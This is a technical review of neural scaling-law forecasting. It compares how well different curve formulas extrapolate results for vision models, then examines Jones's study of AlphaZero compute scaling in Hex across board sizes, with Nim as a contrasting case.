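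The extra compute needed for MaMMUT's second text pass probably explains much of CLIP's lead at smaller scales. MaMMUT uses 1.6 times as much compute per sample for the M/16 models, which are typical of the frontier near 10¹⁰ GFLOPs. With 1.6 times the compute at that scale, its predicted error would be 40.8%, lower than CLIP's. The second pass takes a smaller share of total compute as models grow. In segmentation after fine-tuning, MaMMUT overtook CLIP with much less compute, at around 10⁹ GFLOPs, perhaps because writing captions teaches a model more about the parts of a picture.

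When trained on 12.8 billion samples, MaMMUT L/14 beat CLIP L/14 as forecast, but by 1.1 points rather than 2.4. MaMMUT also used about 20% more compute, which adds 0.4 points according to the CLIP curve, so its lead at equal compute was probably closer to 0.7.

At CLIP L/14's compute, MaMMUT's predicted lead over CLIP comes entirely from its lower fitted error floor, which is 7.6% compared with 11.1% for CLIP. The part of the error that still shrinks with scale is larger for MaMMUT, at 10.7 points compared with 9.2. If MaMMUT's true floor were about a point higher, the ranking would stay the same and much of the gap between the forecast and the measured result would disappear.

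The ranking of datasets also held up. The researchers had DFN-1.4B runs only up to about 10¹¹ GFLOPs, where DFN outperformed DataComp, and DataComp outperformed Re-LAION for classification. Published L/14 models trained with at least 20 times as much compute rank in the same order, at 81.4% for DFN, 79.2% for DataComp and 75.2% for LAION-2B. However, DFN had an advantage on this test because its creators filtered the data with a model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

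CoCa also combines matching with captioning. Its curve might cross CLIP's at large compute, but the study had too few small CoCa runs to tell.

A ranking that holds over the tested range can reverse beyond it. Nezhurina and colleagues repeated the CLIP and MaMMUT comparison with a constant learning rate, which needs only one run per model size and saves 98% of the compute. MaMMUT again overtook CLIP between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs, but its fitted floor rose from 7.6% to 19.8%, while CLIP's rose only from 11.1% to 12.1%. With the new constants, CLIP would regain the lead at around 10¹³ GFLOPs, a few times the compute of the largest MaMMUT run. This second crossover may well be an artefact of a poorly estimated floor, but the runs in the fit used too little compute to rule it out.

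## Curve shapes compared on withheld vision results

Repeated data and changes in training may have contributed to the CLIP and MaMMUT misses, so we can't tell from those forecasts how much of the error came from the formula. A cleaner comparison tests several formulas on the same held-out results and keeps everything else fixed. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, and later studies have reused its curves.

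### The four estimators

The benchmark compared four formulas, called M1 to M4. Here $x$ is the number of training examples a model has seen and $E$ is its error:

| Name | Formula | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | $E = ax^{-b}$ | 2 |
| M2 | $E = E_\infty + ax^{-b}$ | 3 |
| M3 | $E = a(x^{-1}+d)^{b}$ | 3 |
| M4 | $\dfrac{E-E_\infty}{(E_0-E)^{\alpha}} = ax^{-b}$ | 4 |

M1 is the plain power law, and M2 adds an error floor. M3, which comes from research on machine translation, also levels off, because $x^{-1}$ eventually becomes negligible next to $d$. Close to its floor, the excess error halves with each doubling of $x$, regardless of $b$. The 2021 formula for vision transformers adds its shift to the compute rather than to its reciprocal, so the shift bends the curve at low compute.

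M4 allows for both ends. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues started from a weighted average of the error of random guessing, $E_0$, and the floor:

$$E = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}E_0 + \frac{1}{1+\gamma}E_\infty, \qquad \gamma = ax^{-b}$$

With few examples, $\gamma$ is large and the error stays near $E_0$. As $x$ grows, $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero and the error approaches the floor. Rearranging gives $(E-E_\infty)/(E_0-E) = ax^{-b}$. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the early flat stretch affects the rest of the curve, and when $\alpha$ is zero, M4 is the same as M2.

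A simulation shows why the early part of the curve, where samples are small, matters. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on artificial data and flipped 20% of the labels at random, so the lowest achievable error rate was exactly 20%. M2 extrapolated well only when they discarded the results from small samples, while M4 extrapolated well with or without them.

### Judging a formula by its extrapolation

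Researchers had usually reported the constants that best fit their data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that this can be misleading, and illustrate it with a ViT-B/16 trained on JFT-300M, a smaller predecessor of JFT-3B. They fitted M2 to the model's 10-shot ImageNet error at up to 500 million training examples, then checked its predictions between 1 and 2 billion.

Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the early results almost equally well. An exponent of 0.24 gave the best fit, but 0.40 gave the best predictions. When two such curves match on the early data, the steeper one has the higher floor, so the best-fitting curve predicted better results for long runs than those runs achieved.

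This is a good way to choose between formulas, but it can't supply the constants for a real forecast, because the forecaster has no results beyond the largest run. The nearest substitute is to hold out the largest available runs and test the formulas on them.

The benchmark measures extrapolation by the root mean squared log error, or RMSLE:

$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log \hat E_i - \log E_i\right)^2}$$

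where $\hat E_i$ is the predicted error and $E_i$ the measured one. Small values are close to percentages. An RMSLE of 0.02 means that predictions are typically off by about 2% of the measured error, or half a percentage point when the error is 25%.

The 72 image curves in the benchmark come from two vision transformers, two convolutional networks and two MLP-Mixers, which pass information between patches through simple fixed layers. All six networks trained on JFT-300M. The researchers then tested them on ImageNet, on bird species, and on two smaller sets of everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and Caltech101), with 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class. They fitted each formula to the first half of a curve's range and predicted the second half. The formula M4 had the lowest error on more than 70% of the curves.

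### Broken neural scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula, which they adapted from one that astrophysicists use. It joins several power laws smoothly into one curve:

$$E = E_\infty + ax^{-b_0}\,B_1 B_2 \cdots B_n, \qquad B_i = \big[\,1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\,\big]^{-b_i f_i}$$

Each of the $n$ factors $B_i$ produces a break, where the slope changes on log-log axes. The factor is close to 1 when $x$ is well below $d_i$ and close to $(x/d_i)^{-b_i}$ when $x$ is well above it, so passing the break adds $b_i$ to the exponent. The constant $f_i$ sets how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the formula is M2.

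Setting $b_0$ to zero gives a curve that starts flat at random guessing and turns into a power law at the first break. A negative $b_i$ can make the curve's error rise for a while, and M1 to M4 can't fit such a rise. Some networks get worse and then better again as they grow, a pattern called double descent.

The formula has three constants plus three for every break, so a curve with two breaks has nine. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit proves little. To choose the number of breaks, they hold out the last few of the points available for fitting and keep the number of breaks that gives the best predictions for them. They also sometimes discard early points before refitting.

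"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" reports that its proposed curve had the lowest extrapolation error on 50 of the 72 image curves, or 69.44%. M4 was best on 10, M3 on 7, M2 on 3 and M1 on 2.

### How much the formula mattered

Counting wins does not show how large the differences were, and the proposers had run the comparison themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, fitted all five formulas to the same 72 curves. Their results for M1 to M4 agree with the numbers that Caballero and colleagues had obtained from the benchmark's creators, but their results for the broken power law do not agree with its proposers' numbers:

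| Formula | Average RMSLE, ImageNet | Average RMSLE, all 72 curves |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.084 | 0.105 |
| M2 | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| M3 | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| M4 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Broken power law, proposers' fits | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| Broken power law, refitted by Lee and colleagues | 0.012 | 0.041 |

Replacing M2 with M4 clearly improved predictions, halving the average error over all the curves and cutting it by four fifths on ImageNet. The benefit of replacing M4 with the broken power law is much less certain, because it lowered the overall average error by about a quarter in the proposers' fits but by only 2% in the new fits.

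Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers chose the breaks. Lee and colleagues report that the code they received did not include this step and that their requests for clarification went unanswered. They therefore tried four procedures based on the description in the paper. The average RMSLE ranged from 0.041 to 0.058 across the four. An unlucky choice would have made the broken power law clearly worse than M4.

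M4 is also sensitive to the fitting procedure. M4's creators published an RMSLE of 0.031 for the smaller vision transformer's 10-shot ImageNet curve, but later gave Caballero and colleagues a figure of 0.007.

M2's poor result on ImageNet is surprising, since an error floor should help. M2 did exactly as well as M1 on 17 of the 18 ImageNet curves, so the fit had evidently set the floor to zero. The likely reason is the flat stretch at the start of the curves. On log-log axes, a curve steepens after this stretch, whereas a floor makes it flatten, so M2 fits best with no floor. M4 can represent both bends. On the benchmark's language-model curves, though, M2 did about as well as M4.

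The broken power law is more flexible than the plain power law, but its error was not always lower. For the smaller MLP-Mixer on Caltech101 with 25 examples per class, the plain power law had an RMSLE of 0.083 and the broken power law 0.193. On a separate set of 192 language-model curves, Lee and colleagues found an average of 0.100 for the broken power law and 0.041 for M4.

These tests are also easier than most real forecasts, because they extrapolate by at most a factor of two. On a curve with an exponent of 0.24, doubling $x$ lowers the error by 15%, and a forecast of no further improvement would have an RMSLE of about 0.10. By that rough standard, M1 and M2 were barely useful on ImageNet, while M4 predicted most of the improvement. But the benchmark doesn't show that M4 would keep its advantage when extrapolating by a factor of 100.

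The 72 curves also provide less evidence than 72 independent curves would, because the 5-, 10- and 25-shot results for a network come from the same training. The curves have been available since 2022, so anyone who proposed a formula later could see the results it was supposed to predict. This matters little for the comparison of M4 with M1 and M2, which are much older and did much worse, but it matters more when two recent formulas differ by a few percent.

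Caballero and colleagues also ran a test closer to the forecasts that a large laboratory needs. They took the compute frontier from the 2021 study of vision transformers, withheld its high-compute end, and compared their formula with the 2021 one:

| Test | 2021 formula | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10-shot | 0.0147 | 0.0088 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 0.0057 | 0.0054 |

This is the held-out test that the original study lacked, and the 2021 formula passed it. At 10,000 core-days, where the formulas give a 10-shot error of about 15% and a fine-tuned error of about 10%, the 2021 formula would typically miss by 0.2 points on 10-shot error and 0.06 points on fine-tuned error. The more flexible formula would have reduced the 10-shot miss by less than 0.1 points and made no practical difference to the fine-tuned one. Both differences between the formulas are also smaller than the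 uncertainty Caballero and colleagues give for the figures.

### Combining several shapes

Lee and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning, which avoids having to choose one formula. The training data were 1.6 million artificial curves, some shaped like M3 or M4 and others with breaks or temporary rises. Given the beginning of a real curve, the transformer produces a range of likely continuations.

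Its average RMSLE on the 72 image curves was 0.028, lower than that of any single formula. Training it only on curves shaped like M3 gave 0.064, and training it only on curves shaped like M4 gave 0.050. Using both shapes gave 0.038, and adding breaks and rises lowered the error to 0.028. The variety of shapes seems to have caused much of the improvement. However, Lee and colleagues had adjusted the artificial curves by eye to resemble real ones, so the test was not fully independent.

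Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, tested a simpler, two-part curve on different data. On log-log axes, the curve is a parabola up to a switching point and a straight line after it. They fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet on a few images per class from a new dataset, then predicted the accuracy the networks would reach with much more of that dataset.

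Averaged over 16 classification datasets, this curve reduced prediction error by 37% compared with a power law, but it did worse on four of them. On the dataset of 200 bird species, its accuracy predictions were off by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the power law.

When Jain and colleagues chose the switching point with knowledge of the later results, the miss fell to 0.7 points, so the curve's shape did not cause the larger miss in that case. The small runs did not contain enough information to locate the switching point, even with the help of a model trained on the curves of other datasets. The researchers also tried choosing it by holding out the last fitted point, much as Caballero and colleagues do for breaks, but this fell far short of the best possible choice.

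### Unified Neural Scaling Laws

All the formulas above follow one quantity at a time. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the broken power law to several quantities that vary together, such as model size, dataset size and the number of training steps. In outline, the formula is

$$E = E_\infty + \left(\frac{1}{G+O}+\frac{1}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

where $G$ is the error that further learning could remove and $O$ is the error that overfitting adds. If $G+O$ is small, the $E_{\max}$ term hardly matters. If $G+O$ is very large, the expression in brackets levels off at $E_{\max}$, so the formula can't predict an error rate of 140%.

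$G$ is a sum of broken power laws. One depends on all the quantities, and the number of steps at which it breaks can vary with dataset size. Each of the others depends on one quantity and describes the error that remains when that quantity is the bottleneck, like the separate parameter and data terms in the common formula for language-model loss. $G$ can also include a term for badly chosen hyperparameters, such as a learning rate that is too high.

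The 2026 study used 23 image-classification tasks. Dataset size and the number of training steps varied in 21 of them. The other two used results from the 2021 vision transformers, in which model size also varied. The unified formula had the lowest extrapolation error on 14 of the 23 tasks (60.87%).

The next table gives the RMSLE for the tests with three varying quantities. The language-model formula in the last column is one that Muennighoff and colleagues developed in 2023 for models that train on the same text several times. The middle column shows the best of three simplified versions of the unified formula:

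| Test | Unified formula | Best simplified version | Language-model formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.254 |
| Bird species | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.265 |
| Language models | 0.0078 | 0.0149 | 0.062 |

On ImageNet, an RMSLE of 0.017 corresponds to a typical miss of 1.7%, while 0.254 corresponds to a prediction 29% too high or 22% too low. For a model with an error rate of 25%, these are misses of 0.4 percentage points and 6 or 7 percentage points. For language models, the same conversion gives typical misses of 0.8% and 6.4%.

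The large gap on ImageNet is due more to the weaknesses of the formula borrowed from language models than to the strengths of the new one. The borrowed formula doesn't cap error at the level of random guessing, and its predicted error never rises with more training. Vision transformers do overfit on small datasets, as L/16 did in the 2021 study, so a formula that can't predict rising error was bound to do badly.

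The comparison with the simplified versions is more informative because they are in principle as flexible as the full formula, so its lead over them can't come from flexibility alone. The lead suggests that the added structure, such as the separate overfitting term, is realistic. But the lead on ImageNet is about the size of the stated uncertainties, and two of the 14 wins were by 1% or less. Caballero and colleagues included no vision formula from another group and again ran the comparison themselves.

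The unified formula did better on language, with the lowest error on eight of nine tasks. In the eight tasks where two quantities varied, its RMSLE was 0.004 to 0.008 for loss and 0.011 to 0.022 for tests of particular skills, such as common-sense reasoning. Its relative error was therefore about three times as large for skills as for loss. The standard two-term formula for language models had errors of 0.017 to 0.072 for loss and 0.021 to 0.052 for the skill tests.

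A formula this flexible is also hard to fit. Caballero and colleagues fit it from 20 random starting points, with 20,000 optimization steps each, and hold out some of the smaller runs to decide how many breaks to allow. They report that it extrapolated accurately from a few runs on one artificial task, but they had far more data for their vision fits than the 29 runs of the 2022 CLIP study.

### Breaks beyond the data

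More data points do not help predict a break that lies far beyond the largest run. Suppose the exponent changes from 0.1 to 0.3 at some scale. If the change is fairly sharp, with $f = 0.5$, then at a tenth of that scale the error is 0.1% below the original power law, which is much less than the difference between two runs with the same settings. If the change is very gradual, with $f = 2$, the error at that point is 10% below the power law, and a researcher with many precise runs might detect the bend.

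Caballero and colleagues measured this limit in 2022 with small transformers that learned to add four-digit numbers. The slope changed at about 415 training examples. Although they averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size, they could extrapolate accurately only after including results from training on at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed results from about 415 examples.

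Their 2026 study reaches the same conclusion for several varying quantities: the fitted runs have to come close to each break before the formula can extrapolate past it. The held-out results only partly answer some critics, who have concluded that the broken power law has little predictive value because it can describe any bend after the fact. The results show that the formula can use a bend that has already begun, as is often the case in image classification because small runs easily cover the flat early stretch. A later bend, such as ImageNet accuracy levelling off, may begin only beyond the largest run, and then all of these formulas would miss it.

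## Hex: predicting play on larger boards from smaller ones

In a board game, researchers know in advance that the performance curve must flatten at perfect play, but they still have to predict how much training compute an agent needs to get there. Jones studied this question for the game of Hex in "Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games". He also varied the size of the problem, which the vision studies did not do, to test whether he could use results from agents trained on small boards to predict the strength of agents trained on larger ones.

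### Hex and AlphaZero

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides of the board, and the first to connect them with an unbroken chain of stones wins. A game can't end in a draw. The strategy is complex, and computers passed human players on large boards only in 2020. Hex suits a scaling study because one number, the board size, sets the difficulty, and the rules are simple enough for a graphics card to play many thousands of games at once.

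Jones trained his agents with AlphaZero, a method from DeepMind that learns a two-player game entirely by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability to each legal move and estimates the result as a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). The search uses these outputs to look ahead. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

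$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that the search has reached by playing $a$ in position $s$, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its weight. When the search first reaches a position, it uses the network's value for that position to update the averages along the path.

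As Zhou and Riis (2022) explain in *Impartial Games*, the network learns to predict, from each position in these games, how often the search tried each move and how the game ended. A search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so imitating the search improves the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger. By repeating this cycle, an agent can go from random moves to expert play without seeing a human game.

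### The training runs and the ratings

Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Their networks ranged from a single layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, with larger networks on larger boards. He varied the depth and width of the network and the length of training, but kept most other settings fixed, including the learning rate and a search of 64 positions per move. He saved a copy of each agent every time its training compute had grown by a fixed factor, for a total of 2,800 copies. The runs took about 500 GPU-hours altogether, compared with more than a million for the 2022 CLIP study.

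Jones rated the snapshots on each board by having every pair play 1,024 games. Moving first is an advantage in Hex, and human players usually cancel it with a rule that lets the second player swap sides after the first move. Jones left out that rule and instead had each snapshot move first in half of each pair's games.

His ratings set perfect play at zero. To locate that point, he also matched the best agents against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes MoHex as combining tree search, pattern matching and hand-written code for detecting connections.

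The best agents won about half of their games against MoHex on every board, which is the most a perfect player can expect against another. But Jones used only 128 games for this comparison. An agent that wins half of 128 games could easily have a true win rate anywhere from 43% to 57%, so the zero point on each board is uncertain by about 50 Elo in either direction.

The lower end of the scale depends more on the assumptions of the Elo system. On a 9×9 board, random play is about 1,860 points below perfect play, so a random player should win about one game in 45,000 against a perfect one. A match of 1,024 games is too short to measure that gap, so the rating system estimates it using intermediate agents, adding the gap between a weak and a middling player to the gap between the middling player and a strong one. If some agents were unusually good against particular opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors,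 the total could be wrong even if each smaller gap looked reasonable.

### A model with two bends

The compute frontier has a similar shape on every board. Agents with very little training play no better than random, so the curve starts flat. It then rises in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute until it reaches perfect play, where it flattens again. Jones tried several formulas for this pattern and chose one with five constants. For a board of size $n$ and training compute $C$ in FLOP (operations), the fitted lines are

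$$\text{plateau} = 570 - 270\,n$$

$$\text{incline} = 510\log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400$$

The predicted rating is the value of the incline, except that it can't fall below the plateau or rise above zero:

$$R = \min\big(0,\ \max(\text{plateau},\ \text{incline})\big)$$

The formula gives all seven boards the same slope, 510 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. Each additional row lowers the incline by 430 Elo. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) identifies this constant slope as Jones's main finding about compute, and notes that a researcher could use it to choose a compute budget for a desired level of play.

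Take a 9×9 agent trained with $10^{15}$ FLOP. The incline gives $510 \times 15 - 430 \times 9 - 4400$, or −620, so the agent should win 2.7% of its games against a perfect player. To find the compute needed for perfect play, set the incline to zero:

$$\log_{10} C = \frac{4400 + 430 \times 9}{510} \approx 16.2$$

That is about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Each extra row adds $430/510$, or about 0.84, to the base-10 logarithm of the required compute, which multiplies the compute by $10^{0.84}$, or about 7.

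The same calculation for other boards gives:

| Board | Random play | Compute for perfect play (FLOP) | Compute limit of Jones's runs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| 5×5 | −780 | 7.0 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| 11×11 (untested) | −2,400 | 8 × 10¹⁷ | no runs |
| 13×13 (untested) | −2,940 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | no runs |

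On every board Jones used, the longest runs had several times the compute that the formula requires for perfect play, so the fit covers the whole curve, including both bends. In the vision studies, by contrast, researchers had to estimate the error floor from runs that had not reached it.

The constants describe one implementation of AlphaZero, and another could be more or less efficient. Jones set the search constant $c$ to 1/16, while Zhou and Riis list values from 1 to 3 as common in other games. The published code contains an error in a related constant, which probably led to the unusual setting and may have affected the results. If an agent learned twice as fast at every scale, all the inclines would shift by about 150 Elo, but the factor of 7 would stay the same. If the error did more harm on some boards than others, the factor would change too.

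### Two figures that do not match the fit

In Jones's fit, the slope is about 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. Each additional row on the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7 and the compute needed to rise above random play by 4. It also widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 Elo.

The slope and the factor of 7 follow from the fitted constants, but the factor of 4 and the 500 Elo per row do not. The distance between random and perfect play is the size of the plateau, and this grows by 270 Elo per row. An agent rises above random play where the incline meets the plateau, at

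$$\log_{10} C = \frac{4970 + 160\,n}{510}$$

so that compute grows by $10^{160/510}$, or about 2.1, with each row.

The four numbers in the summary are also inconsistent. With a constant slope, the distance from random to perfect play depends only on the ratio between the compute needed for perfect play and the compute needed to rise above random play. If each added row multiplies the first by 7 and the second by 4, the distance grows by $500 \times \log_{10}(7/4)$, or about 120 Elo per row. For it to grow by 500 Elo, agents on larger boards would have to rise above random play with less compute than agents on smaller ones.

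Jones's plots, whose rating axis extends to about −2,000, agree with the constants. At 270 Elo per row, random play falls by 1,620 points between 3×3 and 9×9, which fits on that axis, but at 500 per row it would fall by 3,000, which would not fit. The discrepancy remains in Jones's April 2021 revision, and *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey of the field, repeats the factor of 4. The discrepancy does not affect forecasts of perfect play, which depend only on the incline.

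### Predicting boards left out of the fit

To test whether the formula could predict results on boards it had not been fitted to, Jones fitted it to only the smaller of his seven boards and compared its predictions with the frontiers he had measured on the larger ones. He began with the boards up to 4×4 and added one size at a time.

The predictions were good from the start and improved steadily as Jones added boards. He plots the errors as residual variances, on a scale from 0.3 down to 0.003, and describes the decline as exponential. If residual variance means the share of the variation in ratings that the formula doesn't explain, it can be converted into a rough error in Elo. Ratings spread evenly over the 9×9 range of 1,860 points have a standard deviation of about 540, so a residual variance of 0.3 would be a typical miss of about 290 Elo, 0.03 a miss of about 90, and 0.003 a miss of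 about 30.

Assuming that the 9×9 frontier would match the 8×8 one would give an error of 430 Elo along the incline. A typical miss of 30 to 90 Elo would therefore be a small part of the change the formula had to predict, whereas the CLIP and MaMMUT forecasts in the vision studies often missed by more than half of the forecast gain.

The steady fall in error is also about what the geometry of a straight line would produce. Suppose the incline really does shift by the same amount with each row, and that noise moves each board's measured incline up or down independently. A line through the 3×3 and 4×4 boards alone reaches 9×9 by multiplying the 4×4 position by 6 and subtracting 5 times the 3×3 position. An error of 20 Elo on the 4×4 board becomes an error of 120. More boards give the line a longer base:

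| Boards in the fit | Variance of the 9×9 prediction (noise on one board = 1) |
|---|---|
| 3×3 and 4×4 | 61 |
| 3×3 to 5×5 | 12.8 |
| 3×3 to 6×6 | 4.3 |
| 3×3 to 7×7 | 1.8 |
| 3×3 to 8×8 | 0.9 |

The variance falls by a factor of about 70 over these steps, so a straight line with some noise is enough to explain the exponential decline. The decline is still evidence against a curved relationship between board size and rating, because the errors would not have shrunk so regularly if the relationship were curved.

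The test spans a wide range of compute, since perfect play on a 9×9 board takes about 2,400 times as much compute as on a 5×5 board and about 49 times as much as on a 7×7 board. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) include Jones among earlier researchers who did not validate their predictions. That seems too harsh, because predicting unseen boards was one of his main results. But the criticism is fair with respect to compute, because Jones's test does not use the early part of a board's frontier to predict the later part. Zheng and colleagues made predictions of this kind in two single-player games and overestimated the rating by about 80 Elo at 100 times the compute.

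Three things made the test easier than a real forecast. Jones already had the results for all seven boards when he chose the formula, so the 9×9 data may have influenced its shape. The formula also assumes that ratings level off at zero, the rating for perfect play, so it gets that part of every frontier right almost automatically. Finally, he had used preliminary experiments to choose the network sizes and run lengths for each board. Someone forecasting an untried board would have to guess those settings, and a bad guess would leave the agents below their true frontier.

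### How far the formula might reach

Jones did not test the extrapolations to 11×11 and 13×13 boards. An agent needs a little under three hours on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card to come within 50 Elo of perfect play on a 9×9 board. If larger networks used the card as efficiently, the factor of 7 would imply about six days for 11×11 and ten months for 13×13.

Measurement noise should not affect these forecasts much, because seven boards determine a straight line quite well. Rounding is a larger problem, because the published constants have only two or three significant figures. The unrounded constants could give anything from $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP for perfect play on 13×13. Refitting the published data would remove that uncertainty.

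A slight curve in the relationship with board size would be harder to deal with. If each extra row lowered Elo by 10 more than the row before it, a straight line fitted to the boards from 3×3 to 9×9 would miss by no more than 25 Elo on any of them, less than the uncertainty in the matches against MoHex. But at 13×13 the line would be off by 225 Elo, and perfect play would take nearly three times the forecast compute. At 19×19, a size that strong players use, it would take about 40 times the forecast.

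Ratings are also hard to check on larger boards, because MoHex no longer plays perfectly there. Without a perfect opponent, nobody can directly measure how far an agent's rating is from zero. An agent that stops improving may have reached perfect play, or its network may be too small.

The lower part of the curve is easier to check. On an 11×11 board, the formula predicts that agents rise above random play at about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP, and that an agent trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP should be about 1,430 Elo above random play. Training that agent would take less compute than reaching perfect play on a 9×9 board, and rating it would require only games among the agents themselves. Publishing the prediction before the run would make it a forward forecast, which the study lacks.

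### Why doubled compute wins about two thirds of games

In Hex, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about 70% of their games. Jones noticed that a much simpler game gives almost the same advantage. In this game, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins.

If one player draws $n$ numbers and the other draws $m$, the highest of all $n + m$ numbers is equally likely to be any of them. The first player therefore wins with probability

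$$P = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

When $n$ is twice $m$, this is exactly two thirds. Jones suggests that Hex might work similarly. Each agent would have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and the agent with the best strategy in its pool would win. He credits the idea to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and says the match could be a coincidence.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove a formal version of this result. If a player makes $n$ independent attempts at a task and keeps the best, its rating exceeds that of a player with $m$ attempts by

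$$400\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

The quality of the attempts can follow any continuous distribution, because only how they rank matters. A player that makes independent attempts therefore always gains 400 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute.

The measured slope for Hex was 510. At that slope, a player with ten times an opponent's compute wins with odds of about 19 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 at a slope of 400. Going from random to perfect play on a 9×9 board would take ten times as much compute at a slope of 400 as at 510. For the strategy pool to explain the Hex results, the number of strategies in it would have to grow about 19-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

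Training probably beats random drawing because an agent builds on what it has already learned. Liu and colleagues use a gain of 400 Elo per tenfold increase in tokens as the threshold for judging whether language-model agents do the same when they spend longer on one problem. Several agents exceeded this threshold at first, which suggests that their earlier work was helping them. With the largest budgets, all of them gained less.

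The random-number game also doesn't explain why an extra row lowers an agent's rating by 430 Elo, and it has no equivalent of perfect play. Its slope isn't a general rule for learning agents either. Zheng and colleagues measured 241 and 224 Elo per tenfold increase in compute in their single-player games, where the agent with the higher score on the same level counts as the winner. At those slopes, an agent with twice the compute would win only about 60% of the time.

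### Later work on larger boards and other games

No later study appears to have checked Jones's formula on a board larger than 9×9, although several have trained agents on such boards. In *Polygames*, Cazenave and colleagues report the first win by a program over a top human player on a 19×19 Hex board. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes two agents that each learned 19×19 Hex from 500,000 games of self-play, and compares them over 1,000 games against MoHex.

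Neither result tests the formula. Extended to a 19×19 board, the formula gives about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for perfect play, but an agent can beat the best humans and still be far from perfect. Comparing two network designs at a single training length can't show how strength changes with compute. A test would need many agents with different amounts of training, rated against one another.

A strong fixed opponent would help, and the specialized Hex program KataHex could fill that role on 13×13 boards, with its rating as a common reference point. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), KataHex won every game against agents built with general-purpose methods, even when those agents searched 1,600 positions per move. To measure the rating gap, researchers would need agents that win at least some games against KataHex, since a score of zero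 gives only a minimum for the gap.

Other researchers have asked whether a network trained on one board size can play on another. According to *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024), Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv built a version of AlphaZero that plays Othello on boards from 5×5 to 16×16. Its network treats the board as a graph of connected points, so it accepts any size. *From Images to Connections* (2023) tested such networks on Hex and found that some convolutional networks also transfer well. If a 13×13 agent could start from a network trained on 9×9, it might need far less compute than Jones's formula predicts, because the formula assumes every agent is trained from scratch.

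Jones saw no sudden jumps as boards grew or as agents received more compute. A jump might have meant that an agent had discovered a key insight, or that a board had become large enough to require one. He warned that this smoothness could be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

The game of Nim supports his warning. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy has been known since 1901. A player writes the heap sizes in binary and adds them without carrying, so that each column records only whether its number of ones is odd or even. A player who can leave a total of zero after every move will win.

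Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game has only 3,840 positions and the seven-heap game 645,120, both far fewer than 9×9 Hex. The agents could learn to win from the starting position on very small boards, but learning got much worse as the number of heaps increased. On larger boards, the network's choice of moves and its estimates of who was winning became no better than random guesses. The researchers conclude that the method can handle fewer than ten heaps, though they would have expected more than fifty given its success in other games.

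They trace the problem to the odd-or-even rule. In games such as Go, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, so a network can improve by learning approximate patterns. In Nim, hiding a single heap can make the rest of the position useless for judging who is winning. Early in training, the results of self-play games are also unreliable labels, because weak players lose from winning positions. Networks can evidently learn patterns in Hex despite that noise, but they can't learn the odd-or-even rule in Nim, so the cycle in which search and network improve each other never starts there.

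Zhou and Riis did not measure a compute frontier, so their results don't show how much compute each extra heap would require or whether more compute would eventually be enough. They also used a different type of network from Jones. Still, their agents did not make the steady progress on slightly larger Nim boards that someone extrapolating from the smallest boards would expect. A smooth trend across small boards is therefore useful evidence about larger ones only if the same approximate patterns continue to work as the game grows.

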